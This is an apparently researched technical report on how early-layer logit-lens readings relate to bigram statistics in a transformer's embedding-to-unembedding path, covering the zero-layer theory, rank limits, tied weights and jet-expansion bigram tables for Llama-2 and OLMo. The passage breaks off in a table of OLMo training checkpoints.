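# Bigram statistics in the embedding-to-unembedding path and what early-layer logit-lens readings show

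## How a language model scores the next token, and what the logit lens reads

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), update that vector through a stack of layers, and predict the next token from the vector the last layer outputs.

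The logit lens takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to it, which turns the vector into scores over the vocabulary. This gives a ranking of tokens for each layer, which researchers often treat as the model's provisional prediction. Readings from the first few layers are the hardest to interpret. For example, at the token "Barack", an early layer may rank "Obama" near the top, and it isn't obvious whether the text before "Barack" affected that ranking.

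### One token's route through a transformer

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token at every position. In the standard design, described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model first looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, W_E, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. If the text is "The senator thanked Barack" and "Barack" is a single token, GPT-2 looks up the vector for "Barack" and adds a vector that encodes its position. The sum, h_0, is the same in every text that has "Barack" at that position.

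This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which add their outputs in turn. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, then

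h'_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h'_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h'_ℓ)

These are the equations in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the normalisation that most models apply to the input of each part.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, so "senator" can influence the prediction after "Barack" only through an attention head. Each head computes a query vector at the position of "Barack", and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It scores each position by taking the dot product of the query with the key and dividing by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "Barack". A head can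 also put most of its weight on "Barack" itself, in which case what it adds depends little on the context.

The MLP works on one position at a time, using the same weights at every position. It maps the vector to a longer one (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original length. An MLP can therefore respond to "senator" at the position of "Barack" only after attention has brought some information about "senator" there.

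After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then gives one score per vocabulary token, the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

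logits = W_U norm(h_L)

P(token i) = exp(logit_i) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

A model with tied weights, such as GPT-2 or Gemma 2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so W_U is the transpose of W_E. A model with untied weights learns two separate matrices. Qwen2.5-7B is untied, according to *JLence*, a small independent code project that ran lens experiments on Qwen and Gemma models.

Because every layer adds to the stream, the equations above unroll into a sum:

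h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_(k=1..ℓ) [Attention_k(h_(k−1)) + MLP_k(h'_k)]

The embedding of "Barack" is still a term in that sum at the last layer, although a layer may have added something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues call the route from the embedding to the unembedding that bypasses every layer the "direct path".

### Bigrams and collocates

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Bigram statistics are the probabilities of each next token given the current token alone, and one can estimate them from a body of text by counting:

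P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times any token follows a)

Before neural networks became standard, language models often consisted of such counts, over pairs or somewhat longer sequences. A bigram model uses only the last word to predict the next one, so it gives "Obama" the same high probability after "The senator thanked Barack" as after "My neighbour's cat is called Barack".

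A collocate is a word that occurs next to another more often than its overall frequency predicts. The test here is the ratio of P(b | a), the share of tokens after a that are b, to P(b), the share of all tokens that are b. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Obama" makes up 0.01% of a text and 80% of the tokens after "Barack". The ratio is 8,000, so "Obama" is a strong collocate of "Barack". If "the" makes up 5% of the text and 20% of the tokens after "of", the ratio is only 4. "The" may well be the most likely token after "of", but much of its high probability comes from being common everywhere. A reading that ranks "Obama" first at "Barack" and one that ranks "the" first at "of" would both agree with bigram statistics, but only the reading at "Barack" would be good evidence that the pairing of the two tokens matters.

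### The logit lens

For the stream after layer ℓ, the logit lens computes

lens_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The formula is the model's own output step with h_ℓ in the place of h_L, so at the last layer the lens returns the model's actual prediction.

Published versions of the logit lens differ in small ways that matter most in early layers. Barez and colleagues write the lens without the normalisation. The part of normalisation that divides the vector by a single number changes how confident the probabilities look but not the order of the tokens. The learned gains and offsets, and the subtraction of the mean, can change the order too. Versions also differ in where they take the reading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes readings inside each layer, before the attention part and again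 before the MLP. Only readings taken after the first attention part can contain context, but a label such as "first layer" may also cover readings taken before it.

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and researchers quickly applied it to other transformers. Nostalgebraist first used it on GPT-2, with test passages that included part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Nostalgebraist reported that the readings tended to go from uninterpretable tokens, in some of the very early layers, to shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though some of these stages were missing in some cases. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After the fragment "aut", GPT-2 first favoured "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model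 with 175", an early guess was "million", which is easy to guess from "175" with little other context, but the abstract has "billion".

The same experiments compared each reading with both the input token and the final output. The reading was already more like the output than the input after the first layer, rather than shifting gradually from one to the other across the layers. The input token remained partly visible in later layers, where it often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of some 50,000 tokens.

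To explain this, nostalgebraist considered whether the residual stream represents a token by the kind of word that comes after it, but was not convinced, for two reasons. First, GPT-2's layers do not share weights, so each would have to memorise the mapping separately. This objection is not very strong, since one layer could write the information once and the residual stream would carry it onwards. Second, if the idea were right, very early readings should look like guesses at the next token made without context, but they were just as often odd tokens such as "Garland".

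Even a sensible reading is limited evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens is correlational, because it shows at most what information can be recovered from an activation, and later layers may not use that information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for people outside the field, adds that a layer may also hold information the model relies on even when no matching token ranks near the top.

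### What an early "Obama" could mean

An early-layer reading of "Obama" at "Barack" may depend on the context, or it may appear in any sentence containing "Barack". The sentence "The president in 2012 was Barack" cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the context and the bare token favour the same continuation. A more useful comparison is a text in which they favour different continuations, such as "His first name, which he spells with a c, is Barack", where a full stop is a better guess than a surname. If the early reading is "Obama" there too, the context has probably contributed little to it.

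At the other extreme, Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The lens may show C entering the top 20 at layer 6 and ranking first at the final layer. The model predicts C because it followed B earlier in the same sequence. For arbitrary tokens, a table of bigram frequencies would not give this prediction.

An early reading that does not come from the context could have any of four sources. A single reading can mix several of them, because the residual stream is a sum.

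The most obvious explanation for "Obama" is bigram statistics, meaning the model has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in the training text. Elhage and colleagues argue that the direct path tends towards bigram statistics because it has access only to the current token, and they give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of a pair it seems to help represent. But an early MLP also has access to the current token and could add the same information, so finding bigram statistics in a reading doesn't show that they came through the direct path.

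An early reading might instead show the current token. Jurafsky and Martin describe the stream as representing the current token in the earlier layers and, usually, the following token in the highest ones. If so, an early reading at "Barack" should favour "Barack", and perhaps tokens with similar vectors. This is easy to picture with tied weights, because the unembedding then compares the stream with the same table that supplied the embedding. It also complicates the example, since "Obama" could rank high because its vector resembles that of "Barack" rather than because it comes next. The GPT-2 readings of 2020 fit this description badly, because they almost never looked like the input.

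An early reading could reflect overall token frequency rather than any link to "Barack", since common tokens such as "the" might score well at every position. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that frequent tokens dominated the top predictions of early layers when read with a tuned lens, which adds a trained affine map for each layer. With the plain logit lens, most top predictions came from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The paper's explanation is that the logit lens fails to decode early layers, so the largest group of tokens, which numbers in the tens of thousands, supplies the most top predictions because of its size.

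The remaining possible explanation is that the early stream holds its information in coordinates that the unembedding cannot read. A network could rotate its vectors at one layer and undo the rotation later, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the readings in between meaningless. Residual connections make it easy for a model to keep the same coordinates throughout, but they do not force it to. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, cautions that training never prepares intermediate states for the final unembedding, and it restricts its analysis to the last ten layers. *JLence* gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, using a prompt that asks indirectly for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked "Paris" between about 50,000th and 120,000th. A Jacobian lens, which first multiplies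 the activation by an average derivative, ranked it between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10.

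## Theory: why multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices gives bigram scores

The argument that the direct path tends towards bigram statistics starts from a very small model. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which looks up the current token's vector in the embedding matrix and passes it straight to the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside position vectors and normalisation, the whole model is one matrix product:

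T = W_U W_E

T has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry T_ba is the score of token b as the continuation of token a, regardless of the tokens before a. It equals the dot product of b's row in W_U with a's vector in W_E.

### The best scores for a model with no layers

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Logarithms here are natural.) A zero-layer model gives the same probabilities every time "Barack" is the current token, so its loss over a body of text splits up by current token:

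loss = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) log q(b | a)

Here P(a) is the share of positions at which the current token is a, and P(b | a) is the bigram probability. For a single current token, the inner part is the sum of two quantities:

−Σ_b P(b | a) log q(b | a) = −Σ_b P(b | a) log P(b | a) + Σ_b P(b | a) log [P(b | a) / q(b | a)]

The entropy, which comes first on the right, depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The other quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if q(b | a) equals P(b | a) for every b. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly the bigram probabilities. Since a softmax turns the scores into q, the best scores are

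T_ba = log P(b | a) + c_a

where c_a can be any number, because adding the same amount to every score for one current token leaves the softmax unchanged. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, prove the general version for any set of contexts: the logits that reproduce the true probabilities are the true log-probabilities plus one free constant per context. In the zero-layer model a context is just one token. One consequence is that scores are comparable within a column of T but not between columns. A score of 5 for "Obama" at "Barack" and 3 for "Kong" at "Hong" would not make "Barack Obama" the stronger bigram.

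The gradient of the loss shows how training approaches this optimum:

∂loss/∂T_ba = P(a) [q(b | a) − P(b | a)]

Training pushes the score of "Obama" at "Barack" upwards as long as the model underestimates that bigram. The factor P(a) makes the push stronger when the current token a is common. If b never follows a in the training text, the best score is minus infinity, so training keeps lowering the score without reaching it.

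### Frequency and association

The log-probability of a bigram is the sum of a frequency term and an association term:

log P(b | a) = log P(b) + log [P(b | a) / P(b)]

The association term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio used earlier to define a collocate. The invented figures for "Barack Obama" and "of the" give the following values.

| Pair | log P(b) | PMI | log P(b \| a) |
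|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack", "Obama" | −9.21 | 8.99 | −0.22 |
| "of", "the" | −3.00 | 1.39 | −1.61 |

A model that had learned only the frequency term would score "the" 6.21 above "Obama" at every position, including after "Barack". It must also learn the PMI term to score "Obama" above "the" after "Barack".

Bigram statistics and token frequency are harder to separate as explanations of an early reading because perfect bigram scores include token frequency in full. A reading with many common tokens near the top is therefore not evidence against the bigram explanation. Only the PMI part distinguishes a model that has learned which tokens follow which from one that has learned only which tokens are common.

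The frequency term also takes much less capacity to store, because it is the same for every current token. If all embeddings had the same value in one coordinate, the unembedding could store log P(b) in that coordinate. The learned offset in the final layer normalisation could serve the same purpose. GloVe, an older method for making word vectors, provides a similar example because it gives each word a separate bias term. *Why So Down?* (2019), a study of PMI in word vectors, cites earlier findings that these biases correlate strongly with the logarithm of each word's count.

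Elhage and colleagues note that their result parallels one from 2014. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed the skip-gram method of the word2vec software, which learns one vector for each word and another for each word as context. Its training task is to tell real word–context pairs from k times as many false pairs, made by drawing contexts at random according to their frequency. Real pairs turn up in proportion to P(w, c) and false ones in proportion to k P(w) P(c), so the best dot product is the logarithm of the odds:

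w · c = log [P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c))] = PMI(w, c) − log k

Frequency drops out here because the false pairs already contain common words more often. Levy and Goldberg show that a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, leads to log P(w | c) − log k, which keeps the frequency term. The zero-layer transformer is closer to this method than to word2vec, though it differs from both in which pairs it counts. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used contexts of two words on either side, whereas a transformer predicts only the next token, so the order of a pair matters.

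### What a narrow model has to leave out

Levy and Goldberg's derivation assumes that every dot product can take any value, which is true only if the vectors have enough dimensions. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) identifies this as a shortcoming of the proof and gives a formulation without the assumption. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by calling PMI the "rank-unconstrained minimizer" of the word2vec objective. The zero-layer result depends on the same assumption.

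The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If each token's vector has d numbers, the rank of W_U W_E is at most d. In the largest GPT-2 model, where d is 1,600, this product has about 2.5 billion entries but a rank of at most 1,600.

To see the limit's effect, suppose there are three current tokens, "Barack", "Hong" and "Los", and three possible next tokens, "Obama", "Kong" and "Angeles". The matching next token follows each current token 90% of the time, and each of the other two next tokens follows it 5% of the time.

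With width 1, every embedding and unembedding is a single number, and a score is their product. If the embedding of "Barack" is positive, the next token with the largest unembedding ranks first, and if it is negative, the one with the smallest does. The token with the middle unembedding can never rank first alone. Three current tokens therefore have at most two different top predictions, so the model cannot rank the right next token first for all three bigrams.

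Width 2 is enough for an exact fit. Place three vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to one another, and let "Barack" and "Obama" share one of them, "Hong" and "Kong" another, and "Los" and "Angeles" the last. If r is the length, the score of the right continuation is r². The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each wrong continuation scores −r²/2. The gap between them has to be log(0.90/0.05) = log 18, or about 2.89, which gives

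1.5 r² = log 18, so r² = log 18 / 1.5 ≈ 1.93

The scores are then 1.93 for the right continuation and −0.96 for each of the others, and the softmax returns 90%, 5% and 5%. This works even though the table of log-probabilities has rank 3, because the constants c_a are free, and choosing them so that each column adds up to zero lowers the rank to 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the constants can change the rank by at most 1, and that an exact fit exists only if the width is at least the lowest rank that any choice of constants gives.

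With a width of only 2, thousands of next tokens could still each rank first after some current token, if their unembeddings lay around a circle and each current token's embedding pointed towards the unembedding of the token that most often follows it. But the model could not also control which token ranked second. After "Barack", second place would go to a neighbour of "Obama" on the circle, whether or not that neighbour ever follows "Barack". Real models have far more dimensions, but still fewer than tokens, so the same kind of error can occur. In the one-layer model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), which has 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, "utions" has the highest direct-path score after "IN" but never follows it in the training text.

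It is less clear how much a width of 1,600 reduces accuracy in practice. Yang and colleagues argue that the log-probabilities of natural language have a very high rank, but their argument rests largely on how much predictions vary with context. A bigram table has only one column per token, so it could be easier to compress. Levy and Goldberg's experiments give some idea of how width affects accuracy in word vectors. Training on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with k = 1, they found that the word2vec objective missed its optimal value by 31.4% with vectors of 100 numbers and by 7.4% with 1,000. When the vectors can't fit every pair, the word2vec objective penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones. The factor P(a) in the zero-layer gradient has a similar effect, so bigrams that start with a rare token should be the least accurate.

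### The same term in deeper models

Elhage and colleagues extend the result to models with layers by multiplying out the equations, which they call path expansion. Take a model with one attention layer, no MLP and no normalisation. Let t_i be the token at position i, written as a column of zeros with a single one in that token's row. The logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_(j≤i) A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

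where A^h_ij is the weight that head h puts on position j, and W_OV^h is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The direct path contributes W_U W_E t_i, exactly as in the zero-layer model. Each head contributes a token-to-token table of its own, W_U W_OV^h W_E, applied to whichever tokens it attends to. When a head attends to its own position (j = i), it too adds scores that depend on the current token, so even this small model has more than one route for bigram statistics.

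A second attention layer adds paths through a head in each layer, with tables of the form W_U W_OV^(h2) W_OV^(h1) W_E, but leaves the direct path unchanged. MLPs do not expand in this way because a nonlinear function sits between their matrices, so an MLP's output stays a single term that one can compute only by running the model.

In a deeper model, the direct path still has access only to the current token, but the table it holds need no longer be log P(b | a). Elhage and colleagues describe it as "a kind of 'residual'", meaning what is left of the bigram statistics once the other parts of the model have predicted their share. (This has nothing to do with the name of the residual stream.) The gradient makes the idea more precise. Suppose that training could adjust each entry of the direct-path table freely while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The loss would be lowest when, for every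 pair,

average of q(b | context) over all positions where the current token is a = P(b | a)

In a zero-layer model, q depends only on a, so the condition reduces to the earlier result. In a deeper model, it applies to the whole model's predictions. If the layers already satisfied it without the direct path, the best direct path would add nothing.

For example, an MLP might raise the scores of all surnames after any first name. The direct path would then only need to favour "Obama" over other surnames after "Barack". This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that the direct path often seems to help with bigrams that general grammatical rules do not cover. They also point out that the name "unembedding" is misleading. If W_U undid W_E, the direct path would return the current token, which is rarely a good guess at the next one.

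In a real model, W_E and W_U are more constrained than this condition assumes. W_E also supplies the input to the first layer, and W_U also converts the layers' outputs into logits, so changing either matrix to improve a bigram score would affect the other paths through the model.

### Splitting a logit-lens reading

The same algebra splits a logit-lens reading into separate contributions, but the final normalisation complicates this because it is not linear. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the only nonlinear step in layer normalisation is the division by the standard deviation, which multiplies the whole vector by a single number. Elhage and colleagues therefore fold the other steps into the neighbouring matrices and treat the division as a scale that varies from position to position.

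Let M be the unembedding matrix with the gains and the subtraction of the mean multiplied in, β the offset, and s_ℓ the standard deviation that one actually observes in the stream after layer ℓ. If the current token is a, at position i, and e_a and p_i are their vectors, the logits of the reading are

W_U norm(h_ℓ) = (M e_a + M p_i + Σ_(k≤ℓ) M Attention_k + Σ_(k≤ℓ) M MLP_k) / s_ℓ + W_U β

The terms in brackets, each divided by s_ℓ, are the embedding, position, attention and MLP shares. These shares and the offset add up exactly to the reading's logits. With RMSNorm there is no offset, M includes only the gains, and s_ℓ is the root mean square of the entries. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which, as Nanda explains, adds nothing to the residual stream, so these models have no position share. Before the first layer, only the embedding and position terms exist, so a reading taken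 there shows the direct path plus the position share and the offset.

The split applies to logits, not probabilities. It describes one observed reading and does not predict what the reading would be if a part were removed. Suppose M e_a favours "Obama" over "the" by 2. If s_ℓ is 0.5 before the first layer, the embedding share favours "Obama" by 4. If the layers then write large vectors that raise s_ℓ to 2, the embedding share falls to 1, although the embedding has not changed. Removing the embedding would change both s_ℓ and everything the layers computed from the embedding.

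The shares also do not separate the current token from its context. The embedding share depends on the context only through s_ℓ, but the attention and MLP shares can contain information from both the current token and the context. Subtracting only the embedding share would leave behind any bigram statistics that the first MLP added.

The model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has no normalisation, so its logits can be split into direct, attention and MLP contributions without holding a scale fixed. One of its training texts contains "ACETYLCHOLINE" in capitals, and at "IN" the model correctly predicts "E". The top-scoring token was " Mrs" on the direct path, which here includes the position vector, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" wasn't the top token on any path, but it scored fairly high on all three, which gave it the highest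 total. A path's top token can therefore be a poor guide to what that path adds to the prediction.

### Tied weights

For models with tied weights, the zero-layer optimum is usually out of reach. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. In a tied model, before any normalisation, the product is

T = W_E^T W_E, so T_ba = e_b · e_a = T_ab

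When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the table of scores is symmetric, so "Obama" gets the same score after "Barack" as "Barack" gets after "Obama", although "Barack Obama" is common in English and "Obama Barack" is not. Nanda objects to tying for this reason, noting that " The" often follows a full stop but a full stop hardly ever follows " The".

With tied weights, the current token's own score is e_a · e_a, the square of its embedding's length. If all embeddings have the same length, no other token can score higher, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length is largest when they point the same way. The direct path would then rank every token first at its own position, including "Barack" at "Barack". In the 120-degree example, "Barack" and "Obama" share a vector. If the weights were tied and the three current tokens were also possible next tokens, "Barack" and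 "Obama" would tie with 45% each at both positions.

When embeddings differ in length, a token other than the current one can rank first. If the embedding of "Barack" has length 1, that of "Obama" has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, then at "Barack" the scores are 1 for "Barack" and 1.6 for "Obama". At "Obama" they are 1.6 for "Barack" and 4 for "Obama". The score for "Obama" at "Barack" still equals the score for "Barack" at "Obama", but "Obama" now ranks first at both positions, which is the correct prediction only at "Barack". In general, a token can outrank the current token only if its embedding is longer, so the token with the longest embedding always ranks first at its own position.

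The final normalisation weakens the symmetry but does not remove the difficulty. RMSNorm's gains keep the product symmetric, and its division rescales all the scores at a position without reordering them. If the gains are positive, the argument about equal lengths still holds for lengths measured with the gains included. In layer normalisation, combining the gains with mean subtraction makes the product asymmetric, but the asymmetric part has a rank of at most two, which is far too low to store the order of thousands of pairs. The offset adds the same score to a given next token at every position, so it can favour common tokens but cannot encode which token follows "Barack".

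*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) found that a tied matrix becomes more like the output matrix of an untied model than like its input matrix, and that tying improved the predictions of several models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) attributes this similarity to gradients from the output layer, which dominate early in training. Multiplying the tied matrix by its transpose still gives a symmetric table, so a tied model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack" and a full stop after "Obama" has to get most of that difference from its layers.

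### What the theory leaves open

The derivation identifies the scores that minimise the loss of a zero-layer model with enough width. It does not determine what W_U W_E contains in a model with layers, even one with untied weights and perfect predictions. Suppose that perfect predictions require such a model to score "Obama" 6 higher than "the" at "Barack", whatever the context. The direct path might contribute 5 and the first MLP 1, or the direct path −1 and the MLP 7. Both splits give the same predictions and the same loss, but a reading before the first layer would rank "Obama" above "the" only in the first case.

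Training could still make some of these divisions more likely than others. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights of attention-based models early in training. Each set of weights combines three kinds of statistics: bigrams, how interchangeable tokens are, and which tokens share a context. So bigram statistics enter the weights early, but not only through the direct path, and the formulas don't cover later training. In trained models, *Bigram Subnetworks* found that the small sets of parameters sufficient for bigram predictions are concentrated in the first MLP layer. This is as compatible with the zero-layer result as a direct path full of bigrams would be.

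## Evidence from weights: what the matrix product contains in trained models

The theory does not determine what W_U W_E contains in a trained model with many layers, but anyone with the weights can compute it without any input text. One takes the embedding of each token in the vocabulary, applies the final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If the model adds no position vectors to the residual stream, the list for "Barack" is exactly what the logit lens would show at that token before the first layer, in any sentence.

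The four explanations of early readings predict different tables of top tokens. If the direct path holds bigram statistics, "Obama" should score high in the list for "Barack", but not necessarily the reverse. If the path mostly returns the current token, each token should rank first or nearly first in its own list. If it reflects token frequency, the same common tokens should top almost every list. If the embedding uses coordinates that don't match the unembedding's, the top tokens should look unrelated to the current one.

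### Tied and untied models

Tied weights make the table of scores symmetric, or nearly so, which means it can't contain most of what a bigram table needs. According to *JLence*, Gemma 2, which has tied weights, multiplies its embeddings by the square root of their width (about 60 for the 9B version, which has a width of 3,584), stores each normalisation gain as one plus a learned weight, and passes the logits through the function 30 tanh(x/30), which keeps them between −30 and 30. The multiplication cancels out because the final normalisation divides by the vector's size, and the tanh step never changes the order of the tokens. The ranking at "Barack" before the first layer therefore depends only on the embeddings and the gains, and unless embedding lengths differ a lot, "Barack" itself should be at or near the top. This is only a prediction from the architecture, since *JLence* did not compute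 token-to-token scores. GPT-2 also has tied weights, but it adds position vectors to its embeddings, so one has to leave them out or choose a position.

The measurements below are for untied models. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) publish bigram tables for two of them, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They study GPT-2 and GPT-Neo only through readings on example sentences. All four models are older (Llama-2 came out in 2023 and OLMo-7B in early 2024), so the tables are best read as history rather than as a description of current systems.

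### Splitting a nonlinear model into paths

Chen and colleagues' method, called jet expansion, extends the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues to models with MLPs and normalisation. If every layer were linear, the split would be exact. With two layers that multiply their input by matrices A_1 and A_2 and add the result to the stream, the whole model would be

W_U (I + A_2)(I + A_1) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U A_1 W_E + W_U A_2 W_E + W_U A_2 A_1 W_E

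Each term is one path from input to output, and the first is the direct path. A model with L such layers has 2^L paths.

Real layers are not linear, so the output of a layer for a sum of vectors differs from the sum of its outputs for each vector. Chen and colleagues handle this with jets, which are truncated Taylor series treated as functions. The jet of order 0 of a function f at a point x_0 is just the constant f(x_0). The jet of order 1 adds the slope:

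J¹f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + f′(x_0)(x − x_0)

When the input to f is a sum of several vectors x_i, they approximate the output by a weighted average of the jets at the separate vectors:

f(Σ x_i) ≈ Σ w_i J^k f(x_i), where the weights w_i are not negative and add up to 1

The bound on the error grows with the distance between each x_i and the full sum. Applying this step at one layer after another, and finally at the output step, turns the model into a sum of paths. Whatever the paths fail to reproduce goes into a remainder:

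logits = sum of the paths + remainder

This equation always holds because the remainder is defined as the difference between the two sides, so its holding is not evidence that the chosen paths describe the model well.

A single neuron shows the problem. Suppose it outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that its input is the sum of 2 from the current token's embedding and −3 from the context. The input is then −1, so the neuron outputs 0, but it would output 2 from the embedding alone. With jets of order 0 and equal weights, the embedding and context paths contribute 1 and 0, and the remainder is −1, which cancels the embedding's path. Jets of order 1 can reproduce this kind of neuron exactly, but only if the weights are chosen for each input. Here all the weight has to go to the context's path. A table with one row per current token can't include that adjustment because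 it has no information about the context.

Chen and colleagues show that, in the same framework, the logit lens is the jet of order 0 of the model's output step, taken at h_ℓ. An early-layer reading therefore ignores the effect on the output of everything the later layers would add.

For their bigram tables, they keep only paths that avoid attention, use jets of order 0 and evaluate them for every token in the vocabulary. If e_a is the embedding of token a, there are two kinds of path, apart from the constant weights:

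direct path: W_U norm(e_a)

path through the MLP in layer ℓ: W_U norm(MLP_ℓ(e_a))

Here MLP_ℓ includes the normalisation of its own input. A softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities for the next token. Chen, Xu and colleagues ignore position vectors for simplicity in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, an earlier version of the work. This makes no difference for Llama-2 and OLMo, which use rotary encoding, but it would matter for GPT-2.

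Each table also leaves a lot out. The formula for layer 19 feeds just the embedding to an MLP that in practice receives the embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. The direct path and the one-MLP paths are only 33 of the roughly 4.3 billion paths through a 32-layer model without attention. The path count is a poor guide to importance, because most of the long paths may contribute almost nothing, but the tables do not measure their contributions. The tables also omit the contribution of attention heads that attend to their own position.

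### The tables for Llama-2 and OLMo

For Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues list about every fiftieth pair from the 1,000 highest-scoring bigrams. The top pair is "more than". Most of the others form a single word or part of one, such as "system" and "atically", "trust" and "ees", "book" and "mark", and "Bach" and "elor". One pairs "from" with a Chinese character with no obvious connection to it.

These lists clearly differ from a table of common tokens, and only one pair in the sample repeats a token ("he" and "he", which can also form "hehe"). Many of the pairs are plausible collocates. But the procedure for these lists combines the direct path with the paths through one MLP, so either could explain why "more than" appears. The selection is also extreme. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a full table has 900 million entries, and the top 1,000 are about one in a million. A table could have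 sensible pairs at the very top and noise nearly everywhere else. Testing this would require comparing the scores with corpus bigram probabilities across a broad sample of current tokens, preferably after removing the effect of overall token frequency.

Word fragments should be expected among the highest-scoring pairs, because "Bach" as a piece of "Bachelor" has few possible continuations, while a whole word usually has many. A list of these pairs therefore reflects how the tokeniser splits words more than it reflects pairs such as "Barack Obama".

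Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with two versions that Meta trained further on code. In the version specialised for Python, the sampled pairs include two asterisks followed by "kwargs", a common Python idiom, and "Assert" followed by "ions". Neither pair appears in the sample for the original model. The change is consistent with the tables reflecting the training text, but the samples are small, and many pairs in the Python version, such as "transport" and "ation", have nothing to do with code.

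The paths through individual MLPs look more specialised. In OLMo-7B, the path through MLP 3 favours adding "ing" to the current token, the path through MLP 9 favours "'t" and the path through MLP 17 favours "than". In Llama-2-7B, the paths through MLPs 6 and 18 both favour "ing". To check these roles, Chen and colleagues removed each MLP from the running model and measured how much the logit of the favoured continuation changed. The logit fell in every case, but the drop was only 0.58 for OLMo's MLP 3, compared with 9.73 for its MLP 9 and 14.61 for Llama's MLP 6.

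The falls in the logits support the view that these MLPs help produce the continuations. MLPs 9 and 17 are well beyond the first layers, so some of the bigram content seems to sit deeper in the model. But a fall in one logit is weak evidence of a specific role. If removing MLP 9 lowered every logit by about 10, the prediction would not change, and Chen and colleagues don't give the figures for unrelated continuations needed to rule this out. Removing an MLP also changes the input to all later layers, so the fall does not measure only the path that the table describes.

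### "At least" in the training of OLMo

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Chen and colleagues could track the bigram scores over 555,000 steps, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. At step 0 the weights are random and the top pairs are nonsense, such as "ICU" followed by "irling". The ranks of five pairs in the later top-ten lists show how the scores changed (a dash means the pair was outside the top ten).

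| Pair | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 555,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at least" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| "&amp" | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "its own" | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "make sure" | – | – | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| "VENT thanks" | 5 | – | – | – | – |

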